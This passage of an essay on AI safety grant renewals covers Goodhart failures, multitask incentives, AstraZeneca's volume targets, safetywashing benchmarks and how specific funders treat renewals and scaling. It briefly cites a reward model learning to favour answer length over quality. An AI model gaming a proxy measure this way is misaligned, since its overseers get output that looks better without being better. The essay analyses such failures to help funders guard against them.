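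For example, suppose one score in a hundred is meaningless, perhaps because a reviewer mixed up two proposals. Suppose also that a meaningless score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A project that scores 70 has an expected quality of about 58, but a project that scores 90 has an expected quality of only 52, because there is an 88% chance that its score is meaningless. The foundation should check a score that high before relying on it.

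Extremal failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range where it worked. The foundation may have noticed that teams which rule out three or four definitions in eight months tend to be making progress. If it asks for as many as possible, the corrigibility team could have an AI model generate 200 definitions and honestly report that 190 of them fail. Hardly any of the 190 would have been worth considering, so the count would no longer be a good measure of the search's progress. This is harder to foresee than noise, because the foundation could not have learned about the problem from teams that ruled out only three or four definitions.

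Causal failure comes from acting on something that accompanies success without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to favour length. Selecting for high predicted ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. A funder could make the same mistake by requiring a monthly call with outside researchers. If successful alignment teams often talk to outside researchers because they have something to discuss, the requirement won't give an unsuccessful team anything to discuss.

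Adversarial failure covers deliberate gaming, which can begin before the grant does. If researchers know that a funder counts theorems, they can propose whichever project will produce the most. The reward can also change what they do after the grant starts. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The corrigibility team could similarly produce more theorems by adding assumptions to its definition until almost anything about it is easy to prove.

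*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which responds to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that noisy selection doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters in practice because scores are noisy whether or not anyone knows the criteria. Keeping the criteria secret therefore won't reduce noise, and better measurement may not stop a team that is determined to mislead.

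### When rewards for countable work drive out the rest

A team can neglect important work without deceiving anyone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

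The corrigibility team has to look for a good definition and prove theorems, but only the number of theorems can be measured. Suppose the two researchers like the work enough to spend a combined 80 hours a week on it under a fixed grant, and that every ten weekly hours of proving yields one theorem a year. Suppose also that each hour of proving is useful only if the team spends another hour on the definition.

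| Reward for each theorem | Weekly hours on the definition | Weekly hours on proofs | Theorems a year | Useful hours of proving a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Small | 10 | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Large | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

A foundation that looked only at the number of theorems would conclude that the large reward had worked very well. The team is working longer hours and has more than doubled its output, but none of it is useful.

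In the simplest version of the model, even a small reward for proofs would lead researchers to spend all their time on them, because an hour of work on the definition is just as tiring and isn't rewarded. The middle row allows for researchers who care about the definition for its own sake. Many alignment researchers do, which is a reason to think weak incentives will do limited damage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output and the worker responds strongly to rewards. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. Renewal is a grantee's main reward, so the foundation should be most reluctant to make it depend on theorems when it can't assess the definition at all.

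They also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The foundation could pay one researcher a fixed salary to work on definitions and pay someone else for each proof. The drawback is that people often discover what is wrong with a definition when a proof fails, and someone paid per proof has little reason to examine failures.

The foundation can also limit competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure. If the foundation worries that the researchers will take on paid consulting, it can require them to work on the grant full time. That protects the time spent on the definition without rewarding easy theorems.

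### AstraZeneca's volume targets

The drug company AstraZeneca learned that volume targets can distort a system of gates. A candidate drug goes through laboratory and animal tests, then phase I trials (mainly for safety in people), phase II trials (for signs that it works) and large phase III trials. In 2007, the company put a record 36 candidates into phase I, up from 22 the year before, according to Pharmafile's *The Pharmafocus Interview*. It also abandoned only 12% of the candidates it considered for clinical development, compared with about 40% in 2000. Pharmafile presented both figures as signs of progress.

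AstraZeneca later reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010. Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, reports that the company had judged teams by the number of compounds in active testing, which encouraged them to advance anything that met the minimum standard. An exceptional number of its compounds passed phase I compared with the industry as a whole, but a disproportionate number then failed in phase II. In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, the team had lacked clear evidence linking the drug's target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model.

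Teams also advanced back-up compounds that differed only slightly from the main candidate. One project had seven, and all seven failed because of the same toxic effect. Mene Pangalos, who joined in 2010 to fix AstraZeneca's research, said about half the molecules in clinical development had been back-ups, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. He described the old culture as "milestone seeking" and said the company needed to become "truth seeking".

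Pangalos gave another example in BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*. When a trial showed signs of a safety problem, teams lowered the dose, normally until the drug no longer worked. The drug could then pass the safety gate but had little chance of passing the next one. A theorist who keeps weakening a claim until it is provable does much the same.

From 2011, AstraZeneca organised its decisions around a "5R framework", which asks whether a drug has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of candidates that made it from selection to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, which AstraZeneca (2021) credits to the framework.

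The framework may deserve only part of the credit. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the figures in a dispute about animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, used biomarkers, selected patients and tested safety. Many of these changes were part of the framework, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the credit belongs to dropping the volume targets. Another large change seems to have been the growth of precision medicine, which matches drugs to the patients most likely to benefit. According to AstraZeneca's own brochure, 90% of its pipeline used precision medicine, up from 10% in 2009.

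The later projects may also have been easier. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argues that novel biology would be a better test. Other companies were becoming stricter too, and PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* describes AstraZeneca's approach as part of an industry trend. Some improvement was also likely by chance alone, because AstraZeneca started from an unusually bad period and such periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, for the same reason that the project scoring 70 is probably worth 58.

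People can also game the success rate. A company that starts 100 drug candidates and finishes 4% of them gets four drugs, and so does one that starts 21 and finishes 19%. The second company spends much less on failures, but patients get no more medicines. A company could also raise its rate by avoiding difficult diseases.

The evidence that volume targets did harm is stronger than the evidence about what fixed the problem. Near-identical back-ups and ineffective doses are to be expected when people need to get molecules past a milestone. But some of the evidence of harm comes from a new manager describing the system he replaced, and he had a reason to make it sound bad.

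According to Krol, AstraZeneca's phase I success rate had fallen by 2014, while its phase II rate had risen. A foundation should likewise be suspicious if nearly all its grants pass the first gate but few produce anything useful.

### What this could look like in alignment research

Alignment grantees have similar opportunities. If the foundation counts papers, the corrigibility team can raise its count with little extra research by publishing its definition, main lemma, counterexample and survey of earlier work as four papers instead of one.

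Votes on forum posts are another tempting measure, because many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A post about whether AI systems will resist being shut down might interest thousands of people, while perhaps twenty can judge a lemma about systems that rewrite themselves. A team that needed votes would write more posts on topics with wide appeal. The foundation may find it hard to ignore popularity even if it never counts votes, since its staff and reviewers probably read the same forums.

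Experimental teams can point to benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. It combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

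Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 79% and 62% with general capability. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so these two looked much like capability tests themselves. Their scores also correlated closely with the amount of computing used in training. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such general improvements as progress in safety.

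Models have improved a great deal since that study, which used models such as Llama-3 70B. The exact correlations may have changed, but the improvement makes the problem worse for a funder. Suppose a grantee's training method gets a model to 60% on a safety benchmark, and the milestone is 75% within a year. By then a newer model might score 78% without the method and 79% with it. The grantee would pass the milestone even though the method added only one point. The foundation should ask for the same model's score with and without the method.

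A benchmark that tracks capability may still measure a real safety improvement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. The funder's concern is that this improvement would have happened without the grant. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would track capability, so a funder should ask for the measured correlation rather than accept an argument that the benchmark is different.

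Teams can also choose tractable problems over important ones. Suppose the corrigibility team can work on a question worth $1.2 million, with a 25% chance of answering it by the gate, or one worth $100,000, with a 90% chance. The important question has an expected value of $300,000 and the easy one $90,000, but a team that needs an answer to keep its grant will choose the easy one. Letting researchers change the question without permission protects them from being stuck with a failed method, but it also makes this easier. When the team writes down why it changed the question, it should therefore also say what an answer to the new question would be worth compared with the old one.

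Perhaps the safest way to pass a gate is to propose milestones that are already half met. Suppose the team had almost proved its main lemma before it applied, and listed the lemma as its milestone for month eight. If 98% of sound lines of research and 97% of unsound ones would meet that milestone, then meeting it leaves the foundation's estimate that the line is sound at about 20%. The foundation can avoid counting the early work twice by asking applicants for their unpublished drafts and partial proofs, and setting milestones that start from there.

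Gaming milestones by holding results back can do some good. A team with an unreported lemma can spend eight months on a definition that will probably fail, knowing that it will still have something to report. This lets it risk an early failure that the foundation wouldn't tolerate. If many grantees seem to be doing this, the foundation's first gate may be too early or too strict.

### Remedies and what they cost

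Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a measure, which means imagining how people could exploit it before adopting it. The foundation could give a draft milestone to a current AI model and ask it to meet the milestone with as little useful research as possible. If the model finds an easy way, a worried grantee will find one too. This test takes little effort, but Manheim warns against closing every loophole with a rule about methods, because such rules take away the discretion that good people need.

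Using several measures reduces noise. Three independent measures with a reliability of 0.4 have a combined reliability of 0.67, so a project that averages 70 on them has an expected quality of 63, instead of 58 with a single measure. Several measures can also protect work that would otherwise get no weight. Manheim's example is a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, which gives science, art and physical education a weight of zero. Even a rough assessment of the corrigibility team's definition would be some defence against a flood of theorems.

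Using several measures makes gaming harder only if they have different weaknesses. Papers, citations and forum votes all reward skill at writing and promotion, so using all three would add little protection. Each measure also takes time to report, and a long list can leave a team of two unsure what the foundation wants.

A pass mark creates less pressure than a reward for every extra result, because a third theorem earns nothing if only two are required. But Manheim notes that limits can become targets. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to keep crews' hours as close to the cap as possible. Similarly, if the foundation requires two failed definitions, grantees may well submit exactly two.

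Random audits suit claims that somebody can check, such as whether the team did the work during the grant. If a team with nothing to show could win a $200,000 tranche by passing off old results as new, and would lose the tranche and $300,000 in future grants if caught, cheating would pay on average unless the foundation audited at least 40% of such claims. At $5,000 per audit, auditing 40% would cost an average of $2,000 per grant. Audits deter researchers who plan to leave the field much less, since they have no future grants to lose. Honest teams also have to keep records and may resent the suspicion, and checking dates and files can't show whether a theorem matters.

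Outside judges can recognise that a theorem is trivial, whereas a count of results would still include it. But their verdicts are unreliable, and people can game judges too. Manheim mentions currying favour and trying to look productive. Alignment theory is a small field, so a judge may be a friend, a rival or a future co-author of the people under review. Paying for judges from neighbouring fields such as logic or control theory reduces that problem, but they will know less about why the question matters for AI.

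Grantees can set their own criteria, since they have the best idea of what would show that their approach had failed. But they also know which milestones they could meet even if it did fail. The foundation can ask the team how likely it would be to meet each milestone if its central idea were wrong, then ask an outsider the same question. If the team says 10% and the outsider says 80%, the two should discuss the difference before the foundation relies on the milestone. ARC set itself a good criterion when it chose to compete with random sampling.

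The foundation could also wait until the end and reward whatever turned out to be useful, since a team can't easily aim at criteria nobody has chosen yet. Manheim warns that this delays feedback and can look unfair, and suggests leaving only part of the decision until afterwards. For example, the foundation could publish five things it might value and have an uninvolved researcher decide after two years how much each should count.

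If the foundation paid only after judging the results, it would mostly attract researchers with savings or another job, so it would have to guarantee salaries and reserve the later payment for a bonus or a larger grant. Two years may also be too soon to judge the research, as it would have been for Wentworth's work on natural abstraction.

Finally, the foundation could set no fixed criteria and let a programme officer decide. The multitask model partly supports this, because if nothing is counted, a team can't neglect the definition to raise a count. But the team would have a new reason to please the officer, perhaps by adopting the officer's views about which problems matter. Even an honest officer may more easily trust people with similar views, and newcomers would have no rule to appeal to.

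Written criteria don't necessarily prevent favouritism. Manheim points out that managers can apply them selectively to disguise decisions made on other grounds. With or without criteria, the officer should write down the reasons for each decision and show them to someone who has no ties to the team. The foundation could also compare the officer's renewal rates for former colleagues and strangers. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the foundation would have good reason to look more closely, although with only five grants in each group the difference could easily be chance.

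## How AI safety funders handle renewals

AI safety funders publish far more about applying for a first grant than about getting a second. The corrigibility team could easily look up deadlines and selection criteria, but it would have to piece together how a funder treats renewals from contract terms, staff remarks and records of past grants.

### A higher bar the second time

The Long-Term Future Fund used to be an obvious choice for a team like this, because it specialised in small grants to individuals and new groups. The fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records 327 grants worth $12.16 million over the previous sixteen months, with a median response time of 29 days.

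In 2020, Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, said the fund was happy to renew a grant if the grantee was making strong progress and working independently was still their best option. It had recently renewed grants to two people it first supported in 2019. But he expected most grants not to be renewals, and said the bar for renewals tended to be higher because the fund took chances on projects that would probably fail and didn't want to keep paying for those that had clearly failed. This was one manager's description, not a written policy.

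Gleave's reason explains why fewer grantees would pass the second time, but it doesn't require a higher bar. Suppose the fund supports any line of research with at least a 17% chance of being sound. The corrigibility line passes at 20%. After a year without results, its chance falls to 13% (at λ = 0.5), so it fails the same test. In the bandit model, the belief at which a funder should stop is also the same on the first day as after three years. A manager who lowers the estimate for the lack of results and also raises the bar to 30% counts the bad news twice. That manager would even turn down a team whose paper had raised the estimate from 20% to 25%.

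A better argument for a lower bar on first grants is that they show what somebody can do. Gleave pointed out that most employers avoid people who might turn out very well or very badly, and that funded work gives such people work they can show. A second grant usually reveals less about the person, so more of its value has to come from the research.

Gleave's other condition was a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant, because he thought it was hard to do great work independently. This condition could end the funding of someone who had done well. Other managers were keener on independent research, and one reader objected that the existing organisations had too few openings. To meet both conditions, the corrigibility team would have to explain what it had achieved and why its two researchers should not join an organisation instead.

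The fund's bar also depended on its income. The fund raised the bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available, and Bergal and colleagues estimate that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. In 2023, the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the new bar. Some grantees would therefore have failed to get a renewal even though their work was as promising as before.

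In 2021, Nuño Sempere, a researcher outside the fund, used public information to assess how its grantees from 2018 and 2019 had fared. He judged that roughly half had done at least as well as expected, and found too little information to rate about a quarter of them. These were one person's ratings, with no comparison group, and they can't show whether the fund renewed the right people. They do suggest that a funder who relies on public information at renewal will often have very little evidence.

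Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the fund closed in August 2026, after its recorded grants had fallen from 100–200 a year to 20 in 2025. Most of its last $3.7 million was for existing applicants, largely through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million went to its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time staff member and had not published any grants by November. Grantees who had planned to ask for a renewal must now persuade a new funder that may never have read their reports.

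### Conditions and forecasts at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. Manifund counts 232 grants from Coefficient Giving's two main funds for this work in 2025, worth $409 million in total, or about $1.8 million each on average. The funder usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications.

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient, described the process in March 2026. A grantmaker investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation, which needs the support of senior staff. The grantmaker can also suggest changes, such as a longer or shorter grant, or a second half that depends on reaching certain milestones. The milestone condition would be a gate like the one in the corrigibility example. Hazell didn't say how often Coefficient uses such conditions, or what happens when a grantee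 misses a milestone.

Open Philanthropy's last big call for technical work, its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, focused on starting projects and didn't mention renewals or progress reports. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and those who passed that stage sent a research plan, timeline and budget. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and single projects would run for six months to two years.

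The call listed 21 research areas and set a high bar for three, including conceptual research on AI risk and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The corrigibility grant would probably fall under one of those two. However, one of the favoured areas was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to ARC's work, so the funder seems to have been open to theory, at least where researchers could compare its estimates with random sampling.

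According to the call, its priorities reflected what the evaluators knew about and would probably change. A grantee could therefore apply for renewal after two years and find that the funder had lost interest in the area. If the foundation changes its priorities during the corrigibility grant, it should tell the team immediately, so that the researchers don't mistake a change of strategy for a judgment of their work.

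Open Philanthropy's staff also attached forecasts to many grants, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year. In 2022, Javier Prieto, a staff member, analysed more than 700 forecasts that had come due. Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but they were overconfident when they were nearly certain. Overall, they did somewhat better than someone who always said 50%. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, which may have made the results look better than they were.

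Accurate forecasts like these don't necessarily help with a renewal. In the earlier example, a perfect forecaster would give the team a 64% chance of publishing a paper by month eight, but the paper would be weak evidence that the line was sound. The foundation needs separate forecasts for sound and unsound lines, but it can't score them separately because it may never learn which kind it funded. It can still compare the combined forecasts with results across many grants, which would at least expose a programme officer who is too optimistic about everyone.

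### Monthly payments at the Alignment Project

The UK government's Alignment Project received over 800 applications for its first round and shortlisted 101, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Each shortlisted team also had a research sponsor at AISI, who helped improve the proposal but had no seat on the final panel. Keeping sponsors off the panel would be useful at a renewal too, because a sponsor who has spent a year helping a team is likely to want it to succeed.

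UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes reporting requirements that depend on the size and length of the grant and typically include monthly calls with the sponsor and agreed measures of progress. At the end of the grant, the team submits a final report, and UK AISI checks whether the team has achieved all the agreed outcomes. Extra money may be available to teams that provide a rationale, a budget and an impact assessment.

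These terms are officially the same for theoretical and experimental work. UK AISI has no preference between the two and accepts research papers as deliverables. But monthly payment in arrears affects them differently.

The first effect is on cash flow. The corrigibility team costs $12,500 a month. If the funder takes another month to process each report, the team is always owed about $25,000. A university can easily cover that, but two researchers without savings can't. AISI usually pairs independent researchers with an organisation that receives the grant for them, and in exceptional cases it may make one advance payment. A theorist should ask whether the host will pay salaries before the grant money arrives.

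The second effect is that a theorist's monthly report is almost useless for deciding whether the line of research is sound. At λ = 0.5, a month without results should lower the foundation's belief from 20% to only 19.3%, compared with 17.5% for an experimental team at λ = 2.

The report can still show that the team is working. Bergemann and Hege warned that a funder learns nothing from money the researchers divert, and paying in arrears limits that loss to about a month's costs. Bergemann now leads one of the 60 projects. The milestones should describe work the team can honestly promise, such as a written account of one failed definition a month, so that this safeguard doesn't push theorists towards easy lemmas.

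If a team can't finish its project, UK AISI holds a formal review, after which the funders may end the grant or ask for a partial refund "unless valid reasons are provided". The document doesn't specify whether a proof that the original goal is impossible would count as a valid reason. If the corrigibility team found such a proof in month five, it would be one of the most useful results the grant could produce, but a team worried about a refund might not report it and keep working until month 24. The funding agreement is typically not negotiable, so the best place to address this is the project plan, which could list an impossibility proof as an acceptable outcome.

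Grantees who do well on shorter grants may finish before UK AISI opens another comparable round. The project had recommended grants of six to 24 months. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open "this summer". A later notice on the project's website says that UK AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

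### Rounds, small grants and research plans

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes most of its grants in rounds, and a grant in one round does not guarantee another in the next. A returning grantee competes with all the new applicants, and its chances depend partly on how much the donors decide to give that year. Dustin Moskovitz joined SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, for the 2026 main round. The fund had estimated $14–28 million for that round, but Manifund reports that twelve part-time recommenders recommended $63 million across 115 grants.

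A recommendation from SFF doesn't guarantee funding. The head of the organisation that runs the rounds said some applications that evaluators had recommended in 2026 did not go ahead. In October, SFF publicly withdrew a recommendation for John Wentworth, who works on natural abstraction, because it found public statements he had made objectionable. He had already received a faster grant from the fund, but the donors would not pay the rest. A funder can therefore stop supporting a line of research for reasons unrelated to its results. If the foundation does this, it should record the reason so that the next funder doesn't assume the research failed.

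SFF's faster grants could also fund a team between rounds. About 40 people can approve these grants outside the main timetable, each with a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. The corrigibility team might use one to pay for the months between the end of its grant and the next round's decision.

Lightcone Commons, which distributed much of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money, hopes to run rounds more often, with one every month. Manifund reports that it expected to grant about $45 million in the first. *The commons without the tragedy*, on its website, tells donors that they can join and leave at any time and "commit nothing in advance". This makes it easier to attract donors, but the platform therefore can't promise a grantee a second year. Manso's argument for long contracts suggests that if a team has to win over a changing group of donors every few months, it has good reason to choose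 work that will look successful soon.

The corrigibility team would also have a specialist funder, the Corrigibility Research Fund, managed by Max Harms. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The average grant of $16,500 would fund the team for about 40 days. The fund has also awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Prizes don't require a decision about whether to continue funding, but they can't support researchers who haven't finished their work.

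Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who each decide independently what to fund. It publishes the size of each grant and the regrantor's reasons, so the next funder can read them. Publishing this information may also discourage teams from being frank about failure if future employers will read it too.

*Regranting in 2026* describes some small grants that led to larger projects. One regrantor paid for five weeks of Rob Long's time so that he could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million from larger funders. In his final report, quoted in *Regranting in 2026*, he called the grant "absolutely clutch". Supporters of regranting chose these success stories, so they don't show how often such grants work out. They do show that the important decision about whether to continue funding the work may fall to a different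 funder. The first funder can help by passing on its notes, with the grantee's permission.

MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, has a more formal process. Researchers who want to continue into its extension phase submit a research plan. This suits exploratory work because researchers without results can still pass. But writing a plan is easier than doing the research, and in the TASTE study, experienced researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance when they first scored proposals. A plan would be better evidence if researchers had to explain what they tried in the first phase and which failures changed their next step.

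### What records of repeat grants can show

Funders say little about renewals, so an outsider might try to count them. *Announcing Trace* introduces a public database of AI safety funding, run by Manifund, with over 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. Each recipient has only one first grant, so about 2,700 grants, or roughly 60%, went to recipients already in the database.

This doesn't mean that funders renew 60% of their grants, because Trace covers over 700 funders and a recipient's second grant may have come from a different one or paid for a different project. A university with 40 unrelated grants adds 39 to the count. The database also includes some grants outside AI safety, such as those for animal welfare, and rough estimates where funders publish no figures. It itemises only 9% of the giving it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Other decisions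 may be missing altogether. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but it had not published a list by November.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 regrants to 201 projects, so 130 regrants (39%) went to a project that already had one. Some of these may be renewals, but others may come from several regrantors backing the same project at once. The count would also miss a team that returned with a new project page for the same research.

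Estimating a renewal rate requires knowing how many grantees asked for more money and were refused. Grant databases leave out these grantees, along with those who gave up without asking. Without naming anyone, a funder could publish how many grants ended each year, how many grantees applied to continue, and how many it renewed. If 30 grants ended, 12 grantees applied and nine succeeded, prospective grantees would want to know both that 75% of applicants were renewed and that only 30% of grants were.

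Even a complete record would not settle whether the funders had chosen well. In a May post in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that job and funding incentives were biased against ambitious safety research. He wanted to thank people whose ambitious projects hadn't worked out, but gave up on listing them because he was uncomfortable choosing without a more thorough analysis. The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that he was glad ARC had attempted its work, but thought research into the inner mechanisms of neural networks had probably been bad for the field because of what those people could have done instead. Two people who disagree about that would also disagree about which renewals were mistakes.

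### Too few people to review the work

Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He expected them to direct over $1 billion in 2026, or about $17–33 million per person. He made the estimate in 20 minutes, had little confidence in it, and was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers. Still, he had often seen staff at Coefficient reject proposals that might have been good enough to fund, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to assess them properly.

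*We're building grantmaking.ai* makes a similar complaint, especially about small grants. The project it announces tried to help by distributing $1 million quickly. According to Manifund, 33 of the 581 applicants received funding, with grants averaging about $30,000. The shortage is probably worst for grants of this size, because assessing a small proposal can take almost as long as assessing a large one.

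If a grantmaker works 230 days a year and spends a third of that time on other tasks, as Hazell guessed he did, each remaining day has to cover about $110,000 to $220,000 of grants. If time were divided in proportion to money, the grantmaker would have one or two days to decide on the corrigibility team's $200,000 second tranche. That is enough time to read the notes and speak to the researchers, but not to find several outside reviewers and resolve their disagreements.

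The team might not get even that. In the earlier example, a day's review by one person who is right 62% of the time was worth about $23,000. If the grantmaker could use that day to make a $2 million grant 2% better, the gain would be $40,000. Each decision to neglect the small grant would be reasonable, but exploratory work, which is hardest to judge, would get the least attention. The funder would then renew grants automatically or let them lapse, without having chosen either policy.

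Coefficient seems to have a less severe shortage. It has 43 grantmaking staff on teams focused on AI and made 232 grants in 2025, or between five and six per person. But that ratio leaves out the proposals they investigated and turned down, and the time they spent looking for new grantees.

Funders can also decide on small grants quickly if they do little investigation. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, made over 1,200 grants averaging about $7,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and says it decides on its quickest ones in five days on average. That approach would work for a bridging payment to the corrigibility team, but not for deciding whether the definition is any good.

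Slow decisions also mean that a team has to apply well before its money runs out, so a reviewer may not see results from the last few months of the grant. The table assumes a 24-month grant and a sound line at λ = 0.5. For Open Philanthropy's call, it includes the six weeks suggested for writing a full proposal.

| Funder | Time from application to decision | Last month to apply | Sound lines whose first result comes too late |
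|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Up to 8 weeks (stated) | 22 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months (planned) | 22 | 3% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About 4 months (stated) | 20 | 7% |
| SFF, 2026 main round | Just over 5 months (actual) | 18 | 10% |

The loss is worse if the funder's timetable doesn't suit the team. A grant that ends just after an annual round has closed leaves the researchers without money for months, or makes them apply a year early, with half the work undone. Funders can recover most of the lost evidence by letting applicants send new results until the day of the decision. They could also start the renewal review four or five months before the grant ends, instead of waiting for the team to apply.

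There may also be less money by then. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that major donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, have much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another comment suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be much less valuable if one happened.

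That may be true for the field, but it is little comfort to two people who turned down other jobs because they expected a second year of salary. If the foundation thinks there is a 10% chance it won't be able to pay, it should either tell the team before the grant starts or set aside the full $300,000 on the first day. With the money set aside, it can still pay in tranches and end the grant at month eight, but that decision would depend on the research, not the stock market.

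## When to give a promising line much more money

Suppose that by month eight an outsider has confirmed one of the corrigibility team's advance predictions, which raises the foundation's belief from 20% to 71%. The foundation should clearly renew the grant. It may also want to raise the grant from $150,000 a year to $1 million, enough to pay about 13 people instead of two. But the confirmed prediction is almost no evidence of whether 13 people would get results much faster than two.

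Assume that a sound line would keep producing results worth $1.2 million each. With two researchers, it produces one every two years on average (λ = 0.5). At a belief of 71%, each year of funding therefore buys about $430,000 of expected benefit for $150,000. The larger grant would cost another $850,000 a year, and the foundation should compare that with the value of the extra results alone. If p is its belief that the line is sound, it should scale only if

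p × (λ after scaling − λ now) × value of a result > extra cost

The table shows the left-hand side for three situations the team might be in.

| What holds the team back | λ at $1 million a year | Extra value a year, belief 20% | Belief 71% | Belief 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idea that nobody has had yet | 0.6 | $24,000 | $86,000 | $120,000 |
| Time to try more definitions | 1.0 | $120,000 | $430,000 | $600,000 |
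| Computing power for experiments it has already designed | 3.0 | $600,000 | $2.1 million | $3 million |

If the team needs computing power, the foundation should pay the extra $850,000 once it thinks the line is more than 28% likely to be sound. If the team needs an idea or more time, the foundation shouldn't pay the extra money even if it is certain that the line is sound, but renewing the grant at its current size is still a bargain.

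A foundation that wants only one theorem has even less reason to scale, because the larger grant only produces the theorem sooner. If the larger grant doubles the speed of a sound line, the average wait falls from two years to one, while the average cost rises from $300,000 to $1 million. Paying the extra $700,000 makes sense only if the theorem would lose most of its value by arriving a year later, as it might if powerful AI is close.

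### Signs that more money would speed up the work

The foundation can't easily measure a speed-up by counting results. Suppose it pays for a third researcher for a year and thinks this is equally likely to double the team's speed or change nothing. A sound line would have a 63% chance of a result that year at the doubled speed and a 39% chance at the original speed. A result would therefore raise the estimated chance of a speed-up only from 50% to 62%, and no result would lower it only to 38%.

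Looking at how the newcomer spends the year is more useful. If the founders can hand over a list of candidate definitions in the first month, and the newcomer rules out four of them without much help, another researcher could probably do the same. If the founders spend half of each week explaining the problem, the team may have become slower. The best trigger for a large increase is a list of specific tasks held up by a lack of people or computing power, together with evidence that newcomers can do them.

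Training programmes often have enough applicants to expand. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the summer programme that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and admits only 4–7% of applicants, so more money can pay for more places. A conceptual team stuck on one definition has nothing comparable to expand.

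The foundation should also ask where the new researchers would come from. A researcher who leaves a similar team adds only the difference between what they would achieve in the new job and what they would have achieved in the old one. Hiring three people is much easier than dismissing 11, so the foundation could pay for a team of five before it considers a team of 13.

### Small first grants and larger second ones

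Research on US small-business grants gives funders some reason to doubt that a much larger second grant will help. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the Department of Energy's part of the federal programme that funds small firms in two phases. In 2013, a first-phase winner received up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work and could then apply for up to $1 million over two years.

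Officials ranked the applicants in each first-phase competition without knowing how many would win. Firms just above the cut-off were therefore much like firms just below it, so Howell could estimate the grant's effect by comparing them. Her data covered 1995 to 2013, and the average competition had about 11 applicants and fewer than two winners.

An early draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported that the small grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) reported that the grant also led to about two and a half times as many patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them.

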